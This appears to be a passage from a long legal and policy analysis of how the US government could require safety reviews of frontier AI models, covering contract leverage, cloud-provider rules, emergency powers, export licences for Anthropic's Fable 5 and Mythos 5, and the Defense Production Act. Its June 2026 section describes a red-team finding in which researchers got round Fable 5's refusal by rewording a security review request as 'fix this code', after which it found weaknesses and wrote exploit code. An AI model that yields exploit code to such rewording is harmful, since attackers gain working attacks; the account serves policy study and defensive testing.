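Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing cited in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. If the department spent all of it evenly, that would be $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

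The contract mattered more when Anthropic signed it, because $25 million would have been 1.8% of the company's $1.4 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025. The government's leverage from this one contract fell by more than 90% in a year, though the contract's terms did not change.

A developer might still accept a study that cost $5 million, since that is 2.5% of the maximum contract value. But if a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, holding it back for a month would cost about $280 million in sales at the third-quarter rate, more than the Pentagon could pay over two years. Some customers would only postpone their spending, and revenue isn't profit, but a company in this position would have little reason to let an agency delay its commercial releases for the contract.

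A government customer also provides benefits that the contract's value doesn't include. Military work can lead to other sales and give a company experience with secure systems. Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting to get its top secret facility clearance. A smaller developer that depended on federal customers would have more to lose. Agencies could increase their leverage by acting together, but they would have to impose the same condition on other suppliers, or the developer's rivals could take the work.

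Anthropic estimated that the measures against it could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. Much of this financial pressure came from contractors and other customers who feared losing government business if they kept using Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

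A lawful clause passed down to subcontractors could produce a milder version of the same pressure. A large contractor that had to use reviewed models on federal projects might find it easier to use them for everything than to run two sets of software. A developer that refused review and gave up its own government contracts could therefore lose commercial customers too.

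## Using cloud contracts and rules for cloud providers

A developer that turns down federal contracts still needs computers, and few developers own all the chips they use. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out much of the computing behind frontier models. OpenAI trained for years on Microsoft's machines and has since added other suppliers, and Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's. Because a developer has to reserve tens of thousands of chips well in advance, the provider usually knows about a large training run before it starts, when a study would be most useful. These four companies also sell to the government, so officials could put a condition in their federal contracts or regulate them directly.

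Either way, a provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long, but it doesn't normally read the customer's code or data. It could check that a developer had filed a study, but it wouldn't have the information to write one itself.

### What federal cloud contracts require now

The Pentagon awarded its shared cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to the same four companies in December 2022. They compete for individual orders under the contract, which has a ceiling of $9 billion and could run to mid-2028. The Pentagon's standard cloud clause requires a provider to keep government data in the United States unless an official agrees otherwise, to report cyber incidents that affect the service, and to let investigators into buildings that hold the data. The department also has a say in who works on its systems. In July 2025 reporters revealed that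 Microsoft was using engineers in China, supervised by American "digital escorts", to help maintain some of those systems. Microsoft stopped within days, and the Pentagon later banned the practice.

Civilian agencies rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011. In the traditional process, an independent assessor tests a cloud service against a government list of security controls, and the provider keeps reporting on weaknesses for as long as agencies use the service. In December 2022, Congress wrote the programme into law for five years.

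A FedRAMP authorisation covers a particular service, not the whole company. The service can be large, since some authorisations cover commercial data centres that agencies share with private customers. Even there, the assessor checks whether the provider keeps its customers apart, not what the other customers are computing. The statute limits FedRAMP to services that process unclassified information used by agencies, and a private training run involves none. FedRAMP officials could reasonably ask how a provider would stop a customer's model from breaking into an agency's rented machines, but they would struggle to justify asking what the model knows about biological viruses.

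### A clause about other customers

Neither arrangement requires a provider to report or refuse a private training run, so officials would need a new clause. For example, the clause could require the Pentagon's cloud providers to report every customer that reserves enough chips to train a frontier model. LawAI has suggested a similar contract condition for hardware, under which contractors would report their purchases and sales of AI chips. The government would have to connect the clause to economical and efficient purchasing. Its argument would be much stronger for a customer that shares machines with an agency than for one that trains in a separate, distant data centre.

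Privacy law is a further obstacle. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a company that sells storage or processing to the public generally may not give customer records to the government unless there is legal process, the customer consents, or another exception applies. A clause that required providers to hand over the records anyway would have the same defect as Clinton's order in Reich, because it would override a federal statute. The clause could avoid this problem by requiring providers to include customer consent in their terms of service, which a developer that needed the chips would probably accept.

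A duty to refuse customers would be much harder to defend. Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, which Judge Lin found unlawful, would have had this effect if read literally, because Amazon and Google could no longer have rented Anthropic the computers it trains on. A neutral clause would have a better chance in court, but it would still amount to licensing private training through the cloud provider's contract. Courts that rejected the vaccine requirement for contractors would probably reject this too.

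Whether providers would accept a new clause depends partly on how much federal work is worth to them. If the military spent up to the $9 billion ceiling and the four companies shared it equally, each would receive about $400 million a year. For Amazon, that is less than half of 1% of its cloud sales, which were about $108 billion in 2024. Federal work as a whole is worth far more, since intelligence agencies and civilian departments buy separately, and a large provider would be reluctant to give it all up. Providers might therefore accept a reporting clause, but they might refuse one that drove away their biggest AI customers. Smaller companies with little federal work would be happy to take those customers.

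### From Executive Order 13984 to the 2024 proposal

A regulation would bind providers whether or not they sold anything to the government. The closest thing to such a regulation began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers to attack American targets and moving to new servers before investigators caught up. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing on which customers run their own software) to identify their foreign customers. According to the law firm Wiley's *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud Software and Remote Computing Services*, the records would include a customer's name, national identification number, source of payment and IP addresses.

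Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21. Some warned that competent hackers would get past an identity check, and others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the project to AI by adding a duty to report certain training runs. In January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, combined the two orders in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report to Commerce when a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

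Commerce put off setting the technical threshold. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* noted that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. That breadth would suit a general review, because nobody knows before training exactly what a model will be able to do.

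The training report gave Commerce information but no power to stop the run. Under a separate part of the proposal, called special measures, Commerce could, after an investigation, prohibit or put conditions on cloud accounts held by a foreign person with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or by people in a country where many foreign persons used American cloud services for such activity. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, also read the proposal as letting Commerce block or put conditions on some customers' use of the cloud. In theory, Commerce could require a safety study as a condition. But it would first need evidence of malicious activity, and a reputable foreign company planning its first big model would have no history of it.

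Commenters disagreed about whether Commerce should go ahead. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks but wanted Commerce to delay the AI reporting requirement until allies had adopted matching rules. Their advice makes sense if a customer can rent equivalent chips from a provider in another country. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly and burdensome and asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order.

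President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. His own 2021 order stayed in force, so Commerce could still finish the identity checks. The department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed.

### Why the emergency law needs a foreign party

Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once the president declares a national emergency, the act allows the government to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions involving a foreign country or national. IEEPA is the usual basis for sanctions. LawAI counted 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, 65 of which relied solely or primarily on IEEPA.

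IEEPA requires a foreign threat because of how presidents had used an earlier law. Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War statute. In 1977 Congress confined that act to wartime and wrote IEEPA, a narrower law for peacetime. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States, and the president may use IEEPA's powers only against the threat named in the emergency.

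Courts have sometimes interpreted "foreign" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit let the government freeze an Illinois charity's assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act because foreigners had a beneficial interest in them. A government lawyer might make the same argument about an American developer with a foreign sovereign wealth fund among its shareholders. That might satisfy the act's rule about foreign interests, but the government would still need a foreign threat, and the danger from a model that Americans train in Texas does not come from the fund. The Supreme Court has also become less willing to read the act broadly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that the act's power to regulate imports does not include tariffs.

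The national emergency behind the cloud rule also limits which questions a study could include. It dates from 2015 and concerns malicious cyber activity from abroad, so it would cover questions about a model's hacking skills but not about pathogens. A separate emergency, in force since 1994, covers the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The president could rely on that one for biological questions or declare a new one.

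Within these limits, the act can carry a maximum civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction, or $2 billion for a $1 billion cloud deal. By contrast, a provider that broke a contract clause would usually risk only its federal business.

### The exception for information

Congress also barred the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", trade in information or informational materials. It added this exception in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. Congress wrote the exception with books and films in mind, but one set of rules for cloud providers has already failed because of it.

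In 2020 the Trump administration used IEEPA to forbid American companies to provide TikTok with internet hosting and other services. TikTok users sued in Pennsylvania, and the company sued in Washington. The government said it was regulating business deals, not videos. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020) and *TikTok v. Trump* (2020), two district judges blocked the restrictions, finding that they probably regulated the exchange of informational materials at least indirectly.

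LawAI is unsure whether the exception covers sending a model's weights abroad. One way to approach the question is through Treasury's sanctions rules, which deny the exception to material that is not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the deal. The Third Circuit accepted that reading in *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), when it upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold software to Iran. Finished weights exist before anyone buys them, whereas a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until the customer asks for it. On this view, a developer selling weights could have a better claim to the exception than one selling subscriptions, although a court might find that result odd.

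Renting out chips is safer to regulate because a processor is not information, but an IEEPA rule on chip rental would reach only foreign customers. Officials could reach American developers only through their foreign sales. LawAI suggests requiring US labs to undergo safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad. That would come close to a NEPA-style review, with a real power to refuse, and few large developers would give up foreign sales to avoid it. However, this version is the most vulnerable to a legal challenge based on the TikTok rulings. A developer could also train the model, use it internally and sell it to Americans while waiting for permission.

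### Bills and rules on renting chips

Congress has focused more on foreigners who rent American chips than on what American developers do with them. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that export law generally controls the movement of a chip, not its remote use. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Southeast Asia that it was not allowed to buy. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) said that Commerce had "no authority to require a license" for such rentals.

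The Remote Access Security Act would supply that authority. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and the Senate version was still awaiting a vote at the end of July. The bill would let Commerce control a foreign person's use of a chip over a network if that use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Commerce would choose the chips, countries and licence conditions. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill from June, would only let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

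Commerce issued a new rule without waiting for either bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and controls the chips rather than their rental. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Social media feeds and shopping recommendations are exempt.

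Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses. The rule shows that Commerce is willing to make data centres investigate their customers and count the computing they sell. A January 2026 chip export rule in the Federal Register had already imposed a similar duty, requiring the foreign recipient to screen its own customers as a condition of the licence, but neither rule requires a study of any model.

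### Three training runs in Virginia

Suppose three companies start training runs of the same size in Virginia. A French start-up and an American one rent chips from Amazon, while Google uses its own. Under the 2024 proposal, Amazon would have reported the French run, and nobody would have reported the other two.

The proposal did not cover Google's training run because it applied to providers that sell computing to customers, and Google's run has no customer. Meta and xAI also train in their own data centres. A developer that rents an empty building and installs its own chips would probably not be covered either, because its landlord supplies only space and power. Commerce could rewrite the definition to cover anyone who operates a large enough cluster, but IEEPA would still require a foreign party.

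The American start-up would have to prove its identity, because Amazon has to check every customer to find the foreign ones. It would have no obligations after that. But a customer's nationality can depend merely on which company signs the cloud contract. If a British subsidiary of the start-up signed instead of its American parent, the run might become reportable.

A contract clause could cover the American customer, and perhaps Google too, since Google is a federal contractor. But it would give the providers conflicts of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own models, and they would collect rivals' training plans and perhaps decide whether those rivals could proceed. Amazon and Google have also invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they would have reasons to be strict with some customers and lenient with others.

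It would be better for the developer to send its study straight to an agency and get a receipt. The cloud provider would then only have to check for the receipt before providing the chips, rather than judge the study itself. The provider would also need a receipt for its own training runs. The agency would have to add up reservations across providers, because otherwise a developer could stay under the threshold by splitting one run between two clouds.

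## Using export licences

Rules for cloud providers mostly give the government information about a training run, while export licensing lets the Commerce Department decide whether a model can be exported and on what conditions. In June 2026 Commerce used this power against Anthropic, which withdrew its two most capable models worldwide within hours. It is doubtful that export law allowed Commerce to do this, and no court has ruled on the question.

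### When an export needs a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations and issues export licences.

An exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items in technical terms and gives each entry a code. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends largely on where it is going. The exporter must also check the customer against a separate list of restricted companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Cambricon, a Chinese chip firm that the Commerce Department listed for allegedly trying to acquire US products for China's military.

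An item on neither list can still need a licence because of its end use. Anyone exporting an item needs a licence if they know it will help someone make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Being aware of a high probability that it will counts as knowledge, and so does deliberately avoiding the facts.

When Commerce knows of a risk that an exporter has missed, it can notify the company that a particular export needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once. Lawyers call the written notice an "is informed" letter. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It does not publish the letters, though a public rule often follows.

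An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer on a work visa counts as a foreign person, but a US permanent resident does not. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

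### The short life of a rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the control list, under the code 4E091. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The "E" in the code classifies the weights as technology rather than software, which is marked with a "D". This classification affects foreign staff because the deemed export rule covers all controlled technology, but the only software it covers is source code.

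Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. When Anthropic launched its new models a year later, the list had no working entry for them or their weights, so Commerce had to use a letter.

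### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards.

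Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says they took open-source code with known weaknesses, added some code with deliberate flaws, and asked the models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. When the researchers instead asked it to "fix this code", it identified several weaknesses and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

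Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Accounts of the next few hours conflict. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said officials gave it 90 minutes and no technical details. There may have been another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

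The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

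The letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company could not reliably tell which users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Company staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to about 100 named organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

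### What the testing found

Before Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of Commerce that evaluates advanced models, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide licence requirement.

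Anthropic also gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tried, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. These are Anthropic's own results, and it had a strong incentive to publish them. But they are specific, and Commerce has not published a competing analysis.

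The government's best defence is that it could not wait for this comparison. Hoefer distinguishes controls based on what a model adds to existing tools from controls based on what it can do, regardless of what other tools can do. Anthropic's results matter a great deal if the test is added risk, but hardly at all if the test is capability. Hoefer points out that a government can't take a capability back once it has spread, so officials may reasonably act before they are sure. That is a better argument for a short pause than for an order with no end date or published conditions for lifting it.

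Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the process at a House hearing in July. He said that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", and that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global (2026)). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was CAISI's job.

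The government's tests before the launch did not work like a NEPA review, because the government had no licence to grant or refuse at that point. It made its decision three days after the launch, without a public study.

### Weights, outputs and access

A model can reach a foreign person in three forms, and the legal case for calling it an export is different for each.

Model weights are the easiest part of an AI system to treat as an export. If Anthropic sent a copy to a data centre in Frankfurt, the copy would plainly leave the country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mostly affect foreign employees who work on them directly and any copies the company keeps abroad.

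Whether export rules cover a model's outputs is a closer question. The regulations define technology by what the information is for, so a design for a controlled radar part is controlled whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four leading US developers for information about weapons covered by the State Department's separate arms export rules. Every model answered straightforward questions with some information that was probably controlled. The testers did not check the answers by building anything.

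A developer could therefore export controlled technology through individual answers. Rozenshtein thinks this theory might cover answers that help with cyberattacks. But most answers contain no controlled technology. Even on security, Commerce's controls on technology for intrusion software have an exception for people who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, which might well cover a request to fix code.

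The June letter treated access to the running model as an export, which has the weakest support in existing rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who sends a prompt gets a reply, not the model. A deemed export requires a "release", which *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016) defines as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or an exchange of them. When BIS wrote this definition, it explained that theoretical or potential access was not enough. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also treat the use of software over the internet as a service, not an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website in June.

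Commerce could respond that access lets a rival copy the model. In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this risk to the risk of copying from object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet giving a foreign person object code in the United States is not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers a release of its weights.

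The House also acted as if Commerce lacked this power when it passed the Remote Access Security Act to grant it. The bill is weak evidence of what older law means, since it has not become law and Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt. Commerce's own conduct is stronger evidence, because its November rule on rented computing still controls the chips, not the rental.

### How far Rozenshtein and Harvard disagree

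Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than they seem to. Rozenshtein thought the government had a "facially plausible legal framework", while the Harvard essay calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. But Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use was an export, and thought a ban on all foreign access would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous outputs. He was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay could examine the provisions Lutnick had actually used, which weaken the government's position.

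One was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The section applies to any item under the regulations, so it could cover models even though they were not on the control list. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking skills gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. But the provision concerns particular countries, and the letter also applied to people from other countries, such as Canada, and to people with no ties to intelligence agencies. Commerce might argue that the letter had to cover everyone because spies hide their nationality. If courts accepted that argument, the list of countries would do little to limit the provision's use for any online service.

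Lutnick's other authority was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, on emerging and foundational technologies. Under that section, Commerce controls technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public comment. Commerce may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", on technology "identified pursuant to" that process. Government lawyers could argue that an interim control would be useless if officials had to finish the public process first, but the wording counts against them. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler answered in July that no interagency review was necessary, which makes sense for section 744.22(b) but does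 not explain how Commerce's letter complied with section 4817.

Commerce's broader claim, that export law can cover AI models at all, is much stronger. Cremean (2026) argues in *AI Export Controls* that the act authorises controls on dual-use technology such as commercial AI. Congress also declared in the act that the government should regulate the release of critical technologies to foreign persons "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction" (U.S. Code). Commerce could cite that declaration to support a new definition of "release" that includes some kinds of access. Its legal position would be stronger if it wrote the definition into a rule before relying on it, since it can withdraw its own advisory opinions.

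### Published models

Technology and software that a developer has "published" fall outside the regulations. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exception because Fable 5 was so widely available. That seems optimistic, because something counts as published only if it is open to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Anyone could buy a subscription to Fable 5, but nobody could download the model and pass it on. Mythos 5 was not open to the public at all. Just Security's article on outputs reaches a similar conclusion about a model's answers, since each one goes to a single user.

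The exception fits open weights much better. Weights count as published once a developer posts them for anyone to download and share, and the 2025 rule also excluded models with published weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls this perhaps ironic. It is awkward for a review, because a developer could avoid needing a licence by publishing the weights.

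Commerce could narrow the gap in two ways. It already controls some published software, including certain encryption programs and files for 3D-printing guns, and it could add model weights. It can also regulate conduct instead of the item. CSET explains that US citizens, residents and companies may not support the development of weapons of mass destruction, even if everything they use is public. That rule would apply to an American who used an open model to help a foreign weapons programme, but publishing a general-purpose model would not by itself bring a developer under it.

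Section 4817 also forbids Commerce to use its power over emerging technology on anything described in the part of IEEPA that contains the exception for informational materials. The Harvard essay misses this limit when it contrasts export controls with IEEPA. The informational materials exception defeated the TikTok restrictions, so a developer could cite those rulings to challenge half of the June letter's legal basis, although the exception does not protect some items that older export laws control.

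### The encryption cases

The constitutional objection is that a developer needs government permission before it can communicate, which lawyers call a prior restraint. Courts considered this objection in the 1990s, when export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish the source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The panel struck down the licensing rules by two votes to one, mainly because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, didn't set a firm deadline for every case and didn't provide for meaningful review by a court. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government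 relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never produced a decision.

The Sixth Circuit also held that source code was protected speech in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. But it said that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), the government had allowed the export of a book containing encryption code but required a licence for a disk with the same code. A trial judge in Washington upheld the distinction, and an appeals court later sent the case back because the rules had changed.

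Weights are harder to defend as speech than the code in any of these cases. No person writes them, and nobody can read them to learn what their developer thinks. People use them almost entirely by running them, so a court could treat them as a machine. The *Bernstein* panel expressly did not decide whether even object code was speech. A researcher can answer that scientists learn a great deal by studying published weights and a ban on publishing them restricts scientific exchange. That seems right for some models, but the developer would probably still face the Sixth Circuit's test, under which a serious security interest could justify a narrow control.

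Restricting access raises a different problem because a chatbot's answers are text that people read. Americans have some right to receive information even when its author has no rights of its own, and an order that cuts them off from a general-purpose model blocks many harmless answers along with the dangerous ones. The government would reply that it had restricted only foreign persons and that Anthropic chose to shut everyone out. A court might not accept this if officials knew the company could not separate foreign users from the rest.

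The faults the *Bernstein* panel found are still a useful guide, even though the opinion is not binding. The June letter had no published standards and applied "until further notice". A licensing rule with written criteria, a deadline and judicial review would be much easier to defend.

### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled, arguing that no statute authorised the order and that the models were informational materials. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. Rasser writes that Legion told the court the loss of access was making its business less viable.

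Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyers say the case raised wider questions about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The court did not rule on them. A challenge to another short order could also end without a ruling, since the developer has strong reasons to negotiate and customers lose interest in suing once they regain access. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route to release. The threat of using those tools may persuade companies to follow that route, even if a court would eventually reject the legal theory behind it.

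### Building a review into the licence

An "is informed" letter works poorly for a planned review because it goes to one company without notice. Commerce could instead make a rule for all developers. It could identify frontier models as an emerging technology through the section 4817 process, which includes public comment, and then add the models to the control list. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category for items that Commerce has not yet permanently classified. Each licence application would then have to include a study.

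That study could resemble an environmental assessment. The developer would describe what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The alternatives could include a delay, stronger safeguards or a limited release like the one Commerce allowed for Mythos 5. The comparison with doing nothing would cover what attackers can already get from other models, and therefore the added risk that Hoefer describes. Section 4817 already requires officials to consider foreign development of a technology and the effect of controls on its development in the United States.

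Licence applications also follow a set process, which the June letter lacked. The Defense, State and Energy Departments can review them, and under a 1995 executive order the government must normally settle an application or refer it to the president within 90 days. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so they would want a much shorter limit. R Street, a free-market think tank, notes that the June order already contradicted the administration's promise not to require licences for frontier models. A general rule would break that promise openly but would at least treat competitors alike.

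Publication would be harder to arrange. Export law keeps licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary finds that disclosure is in the national interest, so by default the public would see neither the study nor the conditions. Commerce could require a separate public summary, but it would have to connect that requirement to national security or foreign policy, the purposes of the act. Under those purposes, Commerce could ask about hacking, biological weapons and theft of the weights, but would have little room to ask about lost jobs.

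### Foreign staff and the all-American model

Export law's advantage over most other federal powers is that it can apply inside a company before a model is released. Just Security's article on outputs notes that models in internal use may be more capable than public ones and may not yet have their safeguards. Foreign nationals make up a substantial share of the technical staff at US developers. If one of them receives controlled technology, the company needs a licence, even if it never sells the model.

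How early an export licence requirement could trigger review depends on what Commerce controls. Under the 2025 threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would become a controlled item a third of the way through its training. A review at that point would interrupt the run or come too late to affect its design. A control on the source code and technical plans for training such models could apply before the run began, as soon as a foreign engineer needed to see them.

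Whether a company needs licences also depends on what its foreign staff do. Suppose 120 foreign persons work on an unreleased model. If 30 of them handle the weights or the training code, the company needs licences for those 30. The other 90 only send the model prompts, which puts them in much the same legal position as customers. The company could move the 30 to other work and carry on without a licence, but it would lose some of its best people from the model's development. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could keep out researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

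Commerce could do less damage by licensing the foreign staff on condition that the company study the model and control its use. Universities and defence contractors already have technology control plans, which involve logging, staff training and regular audits. A frontier developer's plan could add tests of the model at set points during training. This would give Commerce a continuing review inside the company, which the developer would have good reason to accept.

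None of this applies to a model that only Americans build and use. According to CSET, export law does not cover activities that take place entirely within the United States and involve no foreign persons. Such a model could still help an American criminal or escape its developer's control. To avoid review completely, a company would have to give up foreign staff as well as foreign customers, which few large developers could do for long. But a company could easily do so for a few months by having a small team of citizens and permanent residents train a model and then using it for internal research.

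Selling only to Americans will also become easier. The June order shut down Fable 5 everywhere because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. A developer with a reliable identity check could respond to the next order by blocking only foreign users. Commerce could then delay only the developer's foreign sales, and even that restriction would be incomplete. R Street notes that nothing in the June order stopped an American from asking the model a question and sending the answer abroad.

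## Using the Defense Production Act

A president could use the Defense Production Act on a company whose model only Americans build and use, because the Act, unlike export controls, doesn't require a foreign person or a foreign destination. Congress passed it in September 1950 to equip the country for the Korean War. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic.

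The Act's powers would support very different reviews. Section 705 lets the president demand information. Under Title I, the president can put a government order ahead of a company's other work, or allocate materials, services and facilities. Under Title III, the president can pay companies to expand production. Section 708 lets competitors cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement and gives them a defence against antitrust suits.

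### What developers had to report

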